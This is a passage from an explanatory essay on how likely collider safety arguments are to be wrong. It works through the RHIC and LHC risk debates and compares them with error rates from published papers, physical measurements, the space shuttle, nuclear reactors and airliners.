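Kent disputed both. In his reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he points out that an asteroid or a strangelet can destroy a planet only after it forms. If such events destroy half of the surviving planets in each billion years after formation, early and late planets are equally likely to reach the Earth's age, so the Earth's formation date tells us nothing about the risk. Inferring risk from the formation date works only for catastrophes, such as vacuum decay, that could have destroyed the region before it had any planets. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes in the first version of their paper. In the extended version, they rely on the formation date for vacuum decay and on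 surviving planets and old stars for the other dangers.

His second objection was that the factor of a thousand came from assumptions that Jaffe and colleagues thought likely. Their cautious assumptions gave a factor of only ten, which would make the limit one in ten billion. The extended version keeps the factor of a thousand but states that the result depends on it.

Ord and colleagues see this episode as a demonstrated flaw in an important risk argument, and they stress that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone corrected the argument. In the case where the flaw was worst, however, the corrected estimate is hardly more worrying. If vacuum decay strikes a given place at most once in 1.1 billion years, we would expect up to about twelve strikes there since the Big Bang, compared with about one under the earlier reasoning. The upper limit on the risk would then rise from 2 ×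 10⁻³⁶ to about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵.

### Black holes, three times over

By 2008 attention had moved to the LHC and the possibility that it would create black holes. The usual answer had been that any black hole small enough for a collider to make would evaporate almost immediately, because Stephen Hawking had argued in the 1970s that every black hole gives off radiation. But nobody has detected this radiation directly, and in 2001 two physicists had suggested using colliders to test the theory. Ord and colleagues recount that critics began to ask whether a safety argument could simply assume that Hawking was right.

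Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), which also considers what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. It makes three arguments, and the later ones matter only if the earlier ones fail.

1. Tiny black holes decay quickly. Several different physical theories imply this, so it does not depend on Hawking's calculation alone. Ellis and colleagues add a simple reason: if two particles can combine into a black hole, the black hole can come apart into the same kinds of particles.
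2. Suppose that they do not decay. Most would carry an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them did. Charged particles slow down in matter, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, and billions would have collected there without visible effect. For the LHC to be dangerous, black holes would have to be stable and also able to shed their charge, and physicists know of no consistent theory in which they do both.
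3. Suppose that they are stable and neutral after all. Then either they grow slowly or they grow fast. If the extra dimensions make gravity stronger only at distances below about 20 nanometers, a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it. If growth is faster than that, black holes made by cosmic rays should have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. Astronomers observe such stars at ages that they could not then have reached.

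The third argument also resolves the problem of slow collider products, because a dense star would stop the fast objects that pass through the Earth.

The chance that all three arguments fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first does, times the chance that the third fails if the first two do. If those chances were one in 1,000, one in ten and one in ten, the combined chance would be one in 100,000. Extra arguments reduce the chance of failure less if the arguments share a premise. Kent had pointed this out about Brookhaven, where the limits drawn from observation relied on some of the theory they were supposed to support.

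The first two of Giddings and Mangano's arguments share some physics, but a failure of the first would make the second more secure. According to Ellis and colleagues, a black hole would lose its charge by a process very similar to the one that makes it evaporate. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, a black hole would probably keep its charge, and the second argument would hold. The second and third arguments both assume that physicists understand how often cosmic rays would make black holes, so a mistake about that could damage both, as is more usual when arguments are connected.

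Ellis and colleagues reviewed this work for CERN, along with the other dangers, and concluded that "there is no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC", but gave no probability. Four of the five reviewers, including Mangano, belonged to CERN's theory division, so their review was not a fully independent check on his paper. This matters when estimating the probability that the argument fails, but it is no reason to think the reviewers were wrong, and few outsiders could have done the work.

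### The expected-deaths test

Because the reported risk is effectively zero, any remaining risk comes from the formula's second term, the argument-failure probability times the fallback probability. Ord and colleagues could not measure either factor, so they asked how low the two would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable.

They count the destruction of the Earth as at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths, the population at the time, and leave future generations aside. Suppose that society would tolerate an experiment with at most 1,000 expected deaths. Then 6.5 billion times the overall probability must not exceed 1,000, which means that the overall probability must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 6.5 million. The floor must be below that too:

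P(X|not-A) × P(not-A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

Ord and colleagues next grant, generously in their view, that only one argument in 10,000 of this apparent quality has a serious error. Dividing 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻⁴ gives 0.0015, so the fallback probability must be below 0.15%. If one such argument in 1,000 has a serious error, the limit falls to 0.015%. They consider it too bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument, and say that the safety report should not be the final word.

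Ord's own range fails the test. The correction to Ronald Bailey's Reason article gives that range as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, which means 650,000 to 6,500 expected deaths. Even the low end is more than six times the limit.

The limit of 1,000 was only an illustration, though, and much depends on it. Kent, who had already applied expected deaths to Brookhaven, guessed that most people would not accept more than about ten certain deaths for the sake of running RHIC. Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, thought it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population at all. Kent also took the British limits for radiation from buried nuclear waste, scaled them up to a disaster that kills everyone, and arrived at a tolerable risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. No safety argument could plausibly meet that standard under the formula, because even with a fallback probability of one in a thousand,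 fewer than one argument in a trillion could be allowed to be wrong.

People have made such choices with less care. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, where the figure came from. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

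### The physicists' case

In their revised report, Jaffe and colleagues rely on theory and say that the cosmic-ray limits are not central to the case for safety. According to Kent, their first version had presented those limits as reassuring enough on their own. The theoretical case is still serious. For a collider to produce a dangerous strangelet, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to hold together and carry a negative charge, and a collision would have to be capable of making one. Jaffe and colleagues had separate reasons to doubt each of these conditions. Strangelets are cold and collisions are extremely hot, so producing one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. From the rate at which particles clump together in earlier experiments, they estimated that a typical dangerous strangelet, even if it could exist, would appear once in about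 10⁴⁶ collisions, or with a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's whole life.

They also observed that finding a loophole in the cosmic-ray limits does not make a disaster any more likely. Even if someone shows that the Moon's survival proves nothing about slow strangelets, all the reasons to doubt that slow strangelets exist remain. This is right, and Kent agrees insofar as he insists that an upper limit on the risk is not an estimate of it. All the limits are compatible with a risk of zero, which is what current theory implies.

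The record of mistakes also supports the physicists. Each flaw was in a proof of safety or in the description of one, and none gave a positive reason to expect a catastrophe. Later work often fixed the flaw and still put a very low limit on the risk. This is evidence that the fallback probability, the chance of catastrophe if a safety argument is wrong, is low.

Their case is weaker as an answer to Ord's question. Jaffe and colleagues say that one can trust theoretical arguments when the margin of safety is many orders of magnitude. Such a margin allows for a calculation that is wrong by a factor of a million, but not for a theory that omits the relevant process, because the calculation would then be about something else. Bailey's reply to Ord has the same weakness. He was unpersuaded largely because these "experiments" have been happening in the universe for billions of years, and he cited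 Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate of one in a trillion, which itself comes from a model.

Caution can also do harm. At the Oxford conference where he had objected to Ord's talk, Mangano said that jeopardizing the future of research would be a global catastrophe too. Kent accepts that the benefits of knowledge might justify a small risk, but says that someone would have to argue this openly, and that Brookhaven's defenders had instead called the risk negligible.

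### What the quiet years show

RHIC began running in 2000 and the LHC produced its first collisions in 2009. Neither has caused a disaster, which refutes the view that one was likely. However, the selection effect applies even here, since nobody would have survived a disaster to record it.

The LHC's uneventful run so far does not settle the dispute between Ord and CERN. If the chance of disaster over the LHC's life was 1 in 10,000, the top of Ord's range, the chance of an uneventful run was 99.99%. If the risk was one in a billion, or zero, an uneventful run was only very slightly more likely, so the outcome hardly favors either side. Some of the feared disasters would also not be visible yet. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* describes the feared growth of strange matter as coming after many years of latency, and in some theories with extra dimensions a stable black hole would take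 billions of years to do any harm.

The measurements made in those years are better evidence of safety than the fact that we survived the collisions. Dar and colleagues had found that their supernova argument was some 53,000 times weaker for collisions of lead nuclei at the LHC, which raises their upper limit on the risk from two in a billion a year to about one in 10,000. They wrote that it would be advisable to find a better argument, and RHIC's results later provided the basis for one. The particles from its collisions closely fitted a simple model of temperature and density in which strangelets become harder to make as the energy rises. Ellis and colleagues therefore argued that the LHC would make fewer strangelets than RHIC, if strangelets exist at all.

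A more powerful collider needs a new safety analysis. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the black-hole study for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They recalculated how many black holes the Earth would trap and what would happen to white dwarfs and neutron stars, and ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge.

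### The argument in court

In 2008 Wagner and a Spanish science writer, Luis Sancho, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop CERN from switching on the LHC until there had been further safety studies. Otto Rössler, a German chemist, filed a similar suit at the European Court of Human Rights. Neither court decided whether the collider was safe.

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson, presumably the man who queried Kent's figure, considered what a judge should do with such a request. Because a judge cannot check the physics, Johnson suggests that the court examine whether the experts might be wrong. It could look, for example, at how CERN's defense changed from the claim that black holes would evaporate to the argument from cosmic rays. A judge might find it suspicious that the main reason changed while the conclusion stayed the same, or might think that CERN had replaced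 a weaker argument with a stronger one, as a good review should.

Johnson returned to the subject in the 2017 work on judicial review of hazardous research, where he argues that a tiny risk figure is not robust because the assessment behind it may be flawed. That is a good reason for a court to hear a case rather than dismiss it because the experts' number is small, but it is not enough for an injunction. Every safety report has some chance of being wrong, so a judge who relied on that chance alone would have to stop every experiment that had a safety report. The judge would also need some idea of how likely a disaster is if the report is wrong, and CERN's report contains no figure for that.

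## How often careful risk arguments turn out wrong

Outsiders have examined only a handful of collider safety reports closely enough to find mistakes, which is too few to calculate an error rate. Anyone estimating the probability that such a report's argument is wrong has to use rates of error or failure from other kinds of work, such as hospital prescriptions, physics measurements or rocket launches, and then judge how closely a safety report resembles that work.

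### Theory, model and calculation

Suppose astronomers want to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Their *theory* is a general account of gravity, either Newton's or Einstein's. They can't predict one asteroid's path from the theory alone, so they build a *model*, a description of this particular case. They enter their measurements of the bodies and decide whether they can ignore details such as the asteroid's inner structure or the pull of other planets. In the *calculation*, they work out what the model implies.

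Ord and colleagues look separately for mistakes in an argument's theory, model and calculations. A theory error occurs when the general account is not accurate enough for the question. A model error occurs when analysts apply an adequate theory to a wrong or incomplete picture of the case. A calculation error occurs when they work out the consequences of their own model incorrectly.

Risk analysts more often speak of *parameter uncertainty*, doubt about a number such as an asteroid's mass, and *model uncertainty*, doubt about how to describe the system. They allow for the first by running a model with many values, and for the second by running several models. These methods catch many errors, but a bug in shared code will affect every run, and models built on the same theory will all fail if that theory is wrong. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used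 imperial units and another was written for metric ones. Testing a wider range of values in that software would not have revealed the mistake.

Let T stand for "the theory is adequate", M for "the model is adequate" and C for "the calculation is correct". The argument is sound only if all three hold, so P(A) becomes P(T,M,C), the probability that they all do. The rules of probability give

P(T,M,C) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C|M,T)

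Ord and colleagues then assume that whether someone has done the sums correctly does not depend on whether the theory and the model were any good. The last term then shrinks to P(C):

**P(T,M,C) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)**

Suppose a reader is 99.9% sure of the theory, 98% sure of the model given the theory, and 99% sure of the calculation. Multiplying these gives 96.9%, so her probability that the argument fails is about 3.1%. When the chances of failure are small, the combined chance is close to their sum (here 0.1% + 2% + 1%), so the weakest part accounts for most of it. Complete certainty about the theory would lower her figure only from 3.1% to 3.0%.

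Assuming that errors are independent is reasonable for an isolated clerical slip but more doubtful for a whole project, because a rushed team will tend to make both modeling and calculation mistakes. Errors then cluster in the same reports, so the share of reports with at least one error is somewhat lower than the formula implies.

Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as the reason the formula does not treat the theory and the model as independent. In the nineteenth century Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The modern figure is about 4.5 billion years. He had not allowed for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. A geologist who left it out today would be making a model error, but in Kelvin's day the gap was in the physics, so every model he could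 have built from it would have left out that heat too.

### Slips, omissions and retractions

Nobody has reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues used data from hospitals, where staff do simple arithmetic and mistakes can be fatal. In the studies they cite, between 1.2% and 31% of drug administrations involved an error, with a median of roughly 5%. Between 15% and 40% of those errors were wrong doses, which makes the dose error rate about 1–2%. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better. They settle on an estimate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

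Drug-dosing errors are only loosely comparable to errors in risk assessments. A nurse can give the wrong dose without miscalculating, such as by misreading a label, and a dose is given once, whereas a physicist can recheck a doubtful calculation for months. But a dose takes a line or two of arithmetic, while a risk assessment may depend on thousands of lines of code. Programmers took nine years to find a bug in a widely used Java search routine because it caused trouble only with very long lists. Audits of working spreadsheets have found errors in around 88% of them.

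Published papers contain errors even though they get more checking than spreadsheets. In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. A paper usually contains several results, so the share of papers with at least one flaw may well be higher than 11%, but the share with wrong conclusions could be far lower.

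Ord and colleagues give Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test on March 1, 1954, as an example of a model error. The designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The case shows that experts in a hard science can make a serious omission even when they know that lives depend on the answer.

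However, Castle Bravo is famous because it went wrong, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. To get a rate, someone would have to count all the tests for which physicists predicted a yield, including the ones nobody remembers because the prediction was about right. The same is true of Kelvin's error, and of the biologists who for more than 30 years put the number of human chromosomes at 48 when it is 46.

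Retraction rates can be calculated because the total number of papers is known. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis by Cokol and colleagues of MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical articles, which found that journals had retracted 6.3 of every 100,000 papers. Top journals get more scrutiny than obscure ones, so Cokol and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the rate if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Their estimate was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, or roughly 16 to 160 times the raw rate. Most of the evidence for a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore comes from this adjustment, which is itself an argument that might be wrong.

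The retraction rate could overstate or understate how often papers have serious flaws. It includes fraud, which Ord and colleagues set aside, although 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes. It also leaves out papers with serious flaws that nobody noticed or that the journal let stand. Ord and colleagues therefore treat it as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, which seems right for biomedical papers. It may not be a lower bound in fields where researchers are more careful, and Ord and colleagues accept that papers in the hard sciences may contain fewer errors.

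### Thirty steps

A long argument gives its authors more chances to go wrong. By Ord and colleagues' count, the paper by Dar and colleagues that limited the strangelet risk at Brookhaven to two in a billion a year needs about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. Suppose that each step has only one chance in 10,000 of a calculation or modeling error. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 30 times, so the chance of at least one error is

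1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. With the rate that Ord and colleagues themselves suggest for simple calculations, one in a thousand, the answer would be about 3%.

This assumes that errors in different steps are independent. If one misunderstanding made either every step wrong or none, the chance of an error would be only 0.01%. The rate for each step is also a guess, and it depends heavily on which errors count. Dar and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions at most steps, so their limit might still hold if an error had doubled or halved one quantity. Omitting a whole physical process could invalidate it.

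According to Ord and colleagues, the 0.3% would easily overshadow the risk estimate. But multiplying it by the fallback probability gives a risk above two in a billion only if that probability is above about 1 in 1.5 million. Many readers will think it is, but the 30 steps alone don't establish that.

### Margins of error that were too narrow

Physicists publish a margin of error with each measurement, and later measurements, often more precise, can be used to check whether that margin was wide enough. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) reviewed past measurements of quantities such as the speed of light and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. If physicists had judged their margins correctly, only 2% of estimates would have fallen outside a 98% interval. According to figures from the paper quoted on the blog Overcoming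 Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties did. In seven other sets of measurements, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

One reader of the blog suggested that journals might prefer surprising results, in which case the published intervals could look too narrow even if every physicist had calculated correctly. Robin Hanson replied that almost all measurements of this sort get published. Another reader, Perry Metzger, thought the problem was that no formula gives the size of a systematic error, one that shifts every reading the same way. This explains why physicists find the margin hard to set, but not why they set it too narrow so much more often than too wide.

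In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) repeated the exercise with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics, chemistry and toxicology. He divided the gap between pairs of measurements of the same quantity by their combined margin, defined so that about two-thirds of gaps should be smaller than it. If errors followed the normal distribution (the bell curve), gaps of several margins would be extremely rare. The table compares that expectation with his results for seven fundamental constants.

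| Size of disagreement | Share expected from the bell curve | Share observed | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 margins | 4.6% | 22% | about 5 |
| More than 3 margins | 0.27% | 14% | about 50 |
| More than 5 margins | 0.000057% | 7.8% | about 140,000 |
| More than 10 margins | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 2.9% | about 2 × 10²¹ |

The bell curve becomes less accurate further out in the table. Its estimates are off by a factor of five for a moderately unlikely event and by a factor with 21 zeros for an extremely unlikely one. An analyst who calculates a one-in-a-billion risk from the thin end of such a curve is using the part that has been least accurate.

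Bailey's constants are a small group, and many of the large disagreements come from Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure. Without it, large disagreements are much less common, though still far more common than the bell curve implies. A disagreement between two laboratories also doesn't show which one was wrong. Even so, medical studies disagreed by more than five margins in 2% of comparisons, and laboratories that measured the same sample without knowing each other's results did so in 12%.

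Some of the causes were things no physicist would have thought to allow for in a margin of error. For the first five years of measurements at LEP, CERN's previous large collider, nobody realized that electric current leaking from a local railway was flowing through the beam pipe and disturbing the magnets.

Forecasts have a worse record than measurements. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, compared American energy forecasts for 1990 with what happened. In each of three sets, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987, roughly a quarter of the forecasts missed by more than 100 times the forecasters' own margin of error. He left those out of his analysis because uncertainty about the model's parameters could not explain such large misses. Large errors were still far more common than the bell curve implies, both among the remaining forecasts and in United Nations population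 projections.

Shlyakhter proposed widening a new study's error margins by as much as similar past studies had turned out to need. He tried this on a projection of sea levels. The original model made a rise of more than 150 centimeters by 2050 extremely unlikely. Widening the margins to match the record of errors in physical measurements raised the probability of such a rise 3,400-fold, to 1.8%. He thought policy should follow the higher figure.

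People who give probabilities by judgment alone make the same kind of mistake. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty countries and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. They were especially prone to false positives, so overconfidence can also lead people to overestimate the chance that something is true.

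### One in 100,000

NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which he wrote for the commission on the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

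The shuttles flew 135 times. NASA lost *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. On the managers' figure, the expected number of losses in 135 flights was 0.00135. To find the chance of two or more, note that 135 flights contain 9,045 possible pairs, and that the chance of losing both shuttles in a given pair was one in 100,000 squared:

9,045 × (1/100,000)² ≈ 0.0000009

On the managers' figure, the chance of two or more losses was about one in a million. On the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it was about 39%, more than 400,000 times as high. An observer who in 1981 was 99.9% sure that the managers were right, and gave the engineers the remaining 0.1%, should have been 99.8% sure after the last flight that the engineers were right.

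The true risk was not constant, so neither figure can have been exactly right. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) applied NASA's later risk model to the whole program. It estimated that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, and that changes after the accidents eventually cut it by almost a factor of ten. A news report on collectSPACE gives NASA's estimated odds of a loss as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with *Challenger*'s final flight. If those odds are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 earlier flights without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the later model may overstate the early risk.

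The managers' figure is a poor test of *careful* risk arguments, because NASA had resisted probabilistic risk analysis, which works out the chance of an accident from the chances that individual parts fail. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything". When analysts did a probabilistic analysis after *Challenger*, they estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 100, close to the shuttle's final record of 2 accidents in 135 flights. The shuttle is good evidence against official optimism, but if anything it mildly supports doing the analysis properly.

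A technical argument from the same program is more worrying. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the design had failed. The officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, fitted to data from a similar material. Some of the data points lay at twice the fitted curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted was quite possible. Even if the arithmetic was perfect, the officials did not understand why the rings eroded more on some flights than on others.

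### Reactors and airliners

Nuclear engineers do use probabilistic risk analysis, and their record looks better than NASA's. Under a common standard for existing power plants, the calculated chance of severe damage to the reactor core should be below one in 10,000 per year of operation. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had large core meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the rate the standard allows.

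The earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, and counting them as one accident gives a rate of one per 6,700 reactor-years. Also excluding Chernobyl, because Western countries never used its reactor design, gives about one in 10,000, which matches the standard. But many plants' own calculated figures are well below one in 10,000, and compared with those, the record looks worse however the accidents are counted. With so few accidents, it is hard to say more than that the calculations were somewhere between accurate and too optimistic by a factor of a few tens. The managers' error about the shuttle was closer to a factor of a thousand.

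*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, cites Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX as examples of how badly safety assessments can occasionally fail. Airliners must be so safe that no practical number of test flights could prove it, so regulators rely on the thoroughness of the design and the checking. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software acting on false readings from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing's assessment had assumed that pilots would recognize this and counter it within seconds. This was a model error much like Castle Bravo, but it concerned how frightened pilots would respond to many alarms at once.

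Estimating how often certification fails takes more than two crashes of one aircraft type. As Bishop and colleagues suggest, a company or regulator would have to go through its industry's history and count how often safety claims had been wrong, and how badly. Accidents would provide only some of the cases, since near misses and later analyses also expose false claims.

### Which past cases count

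A *comparison class* is a group of past cases whose rate is applied to a new case. An insurer can class the same man as a smoker, a 40-year-old or a motorcyclist, and each class gives a different chance of death. For risk arguments, the rates differ far more. The raw retraction rate is about 6 in 100,000, while the spreadsheet error rate is 88%, some 14,000 times as high.

The adjusted retraction rate of 0.1% to 1% is a reasonable starting estimate of how often a published scientific argument is seriously wrong. The raw retraction rate is probably too low, because it doesn't count serious errors that nobody caught. Spreadsheets get less checking than published papers, so their error rate is probably too high.

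Major safety reports can get more scrutiny than typical papers. The collider reports had more readers than most biomedical articles, and some of those readers badly wanted to find a mistake, which should lower the rate of undetected errors. Other differences raise it. A biologist who doubts a result can repeat the experiment, but nobody can check a tiny risk of global catastrophe by waiting to see whether it happens, and few people outside the field can follow the argument. A report's authors may also want a particular answer. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, the tendency to reach the result one hoped for, which can affect protesters as well as advocates.

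Comparing the report only with others that dozens of specialists have examined would not help its defenders much. None of those has led to a disaster, but there are too few of them. By the 3/n rule of thumb, fifty reports with no disaster would exclude only a failure rate above 6%. They would not really exclude even that, because an unsound argument about a very unlikely disaster will almost always be followed by no disaster. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 such reports and a reliable way of telling which were sound.

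The number of harmless flaws is just as hard to determine. None of the flaws in the collider reports gave a reason to expect a catastrophe, and Bishop and colleagues have a similar impression of engineering, where false safety claims "seem usually not to be very dangerously wrong". Castle Bravo exceeded its predicted yield by a factor of two to four, which was deadly for people downwind, but learning that a one-in-a-billion risk was really four in a billion would give a reader no reason to change her decision. She should worry instead about the cause of the error, an omitted process, because another omission could make a much larger difference.

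Bailey's data show how much the choice of class can matter, even for the same institutions. He looked at six experienced national laboratories, including those of Germany, Japan and the United States. Their stated margins were quite reliable when they compared physical standards such as length and mass. On his fitted curves, fewer than one in 1,000 of these comparisons would differ by more than five margins, but more than one in 20 would for measurements such as the mercury in salmon. An outsider who knew only that a result came from a leading national laboratory could not tell which rate to expect.

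Shlyakhter admitted that his proposal to widen every study's margins by a standard amount ignores the possibility that some studies are much better than average. He recommended stating the adjustment openly and applying it last, so that a reader who disagrees with it can remove it.

People with a stake in the answer also tend to choose which past cases count. For the shuttle's boosters, NASA's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, used all previous rocket flights, of which 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Engineers do take more care when people are on board, but the officials used this to dismiss the record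 altogether, while citing the history of crewed flight for their own figure. To justify that figure, they would have needed to show that extra care makes a rocket a thousand times as reliable.

Ullian's class of booster failures left out other ways to lose a shuttle. A booster failure destroyed *Challenger*, but *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson 2012) records that debris struck *Columbia* during its ascent and damaged the heat protection it needed to return. A count of booster failures could not have included that, so the match between the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the final record may be partly luck.

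A reader who can't decide between reference classes can try several and see whether her conclusion changes. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, and the fallback probability, the chance of the disaster if the report's argument is wrong, is one in a thousand. Using the raw retraction rate as the chance that the argument is wrong gives a floor of about one in 16 million. Using 3%, the chance of an error somewhere in thirty steps that each have a one in a thousand chance of error, gives about one in 34,000. Both are far above one in a billion, so with either class she should not accept the report's figure as it stands, though this conclusion depends on the fallback probability of one in a thousand.

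## The chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong

Most of the examples so far have used a fallback probability of one in a thousand, which nobody has measured. In discussing the LHC, Ord and colleagues called the fallback probability the "most difficult component" of the formula to estimate and thought few people would dispute that we have very little idea of its value. A picnic planner can look up how often it rains in June, and an editor can count retracted papers, but nobody has a record of how often catastrophe followed when a safety report on a potentially planet-destroying machine was unsound.

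Suppose an inspector certifies a bridge after measuring its cables, and later discovers that he misread his gauge. His discovery doesn't change the bridge's strength, but a driver who relied on the certificate has lost one reason for confidence. Her confidence should now depend on what else she knows, such as that nearly all bridges stay up and that trucks crossed this one yesterday.

### What a flaw can tell the reader

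How much the driver should worry also depends on what went wrong. If the inspector misread the gauge slightly, the certificate is still good. If he measured the wrong bridge, she knows no more about this one than she did before she saw the certificate. But if he measured only the outer width of the cables, and they have rusted hollow, the thing he missed is itself the danger, and she should turn around.

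All of these have happened in science and engineering. When Kent doubled one of Brookhaven's limits by mistake, nobody needed to change their view of the danger. Kelvin's error about the age of the Earth was more serious because, once it was discovered, geologists had to rely on other grounds for estimating that age until someone reworked the models.

Castle Bravo resembles the hollow cables because the reaction that the designers left out of their calculations made the explosion so large. According to Reason, energetic neutrons break lithium-7 up into tritium, which boosts the supply of neutrons. Ord also said in his Oxford talk in July 2008 that Lloyd's of London's insurance models for New Orleans had failed to consider that the levees might fail. An insurer who spotted that gap would have learned both that her estimate was unreliable and how the city might flood.

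Argument failure covers only errors that matter to the estimate, but many published error rates also include harmless flaws. Suppose one report in 100 has a flaw, and nine in ten of those flaws are harmless. A reader can count only the serious flaws, which gives an argument-failure probability of one in 1,000, and multiply it by a fallback probability of, say, one in 1,000. Or she can use the raw rate of one in 100, but then her fallback probability has to cover the harmless flaws too, and it drops to about one in 10,000. The floor is one in a million either way. If she multiplies the raw rate by the fallback probability for serious flaws, her floor will be ten times too high.

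Flaws that are signs of danger can dominate the fallback probability even if they are rare. Suppose that 99 of every 100 serious flaws merely return the reader to an earlier belief of one in 10,000, while the hundredth reveals a hazard with a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. The fallback probability is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

or about one in 900, and the one alarming flaw contributes roughly nine-tenths of it. Counting flaws is therefore not enough. Somebody also has to ask how many of them were like the lithium.

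### How far a report can lower a belief

Many flaws are no evidence about the danger in either direction. Discovering one puts the reader back where she was before she opened the report, so the fallback probability is simply her *prior*, the probability she gave the catastrophe before reading. If the prior is p, then

P(X|not-A) = p

and the floor is p × P(not-A). Her overall probability cannot fall below the floor, so the report can divide her prior by at most

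p ÷ [p × P(not-A)] = **1/P(not-A)**

Suppose her initial estimate was one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and she thinks the argument has a one in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance of being unsound. The report can then lower her estimate by a factor of at most 1,000, to one in ten million (10⁻⁷). This limit is the same whether the report's own figure is one in a billion or one in a billion billion. To get down to one in a billion, she would have to think that at most one such report in 100,000 is unsound.

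This replaces the nearly unanswerable question of what would happen if the physics were wrong with the easier, though still hard, question of what she would have believed without the report. For a collider, she might consider how often large, novel physics experiments have done damage far outside the laboratory. Sandberg recommended something similar in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons*, where he thought people should muddle on, a little cautiously if the experiment is very new, but rely largely on past probabilities.

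The prior must not depend on the report's own argument. Suppose a reader starts at one in 10,000 only because she once heard that cosmic rays make such collisions all the time, and the report gives a detailed version of the same argument. If that argument is unsound, she no longer has a reason to start so low. Her fallback probability is the one she would assign if she had never heard of cosmic rays. If that is one in 100, the floor is one in 100,000.

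### When the flaw and the danger share a cause

The 1/P(not-A) limit fails if teams are especially likely to make mistakes when the danger is real. Suppose there are ten million proposed experiments, of which 1,000 would destroy the world. Safety teams study them all and catch most of the dangerous ones, and nobody runs the ones they catch. Every harmless experiment gets a reassuring report, and one in a thousand of those reports is unsound, though its conclusion happens to be true.

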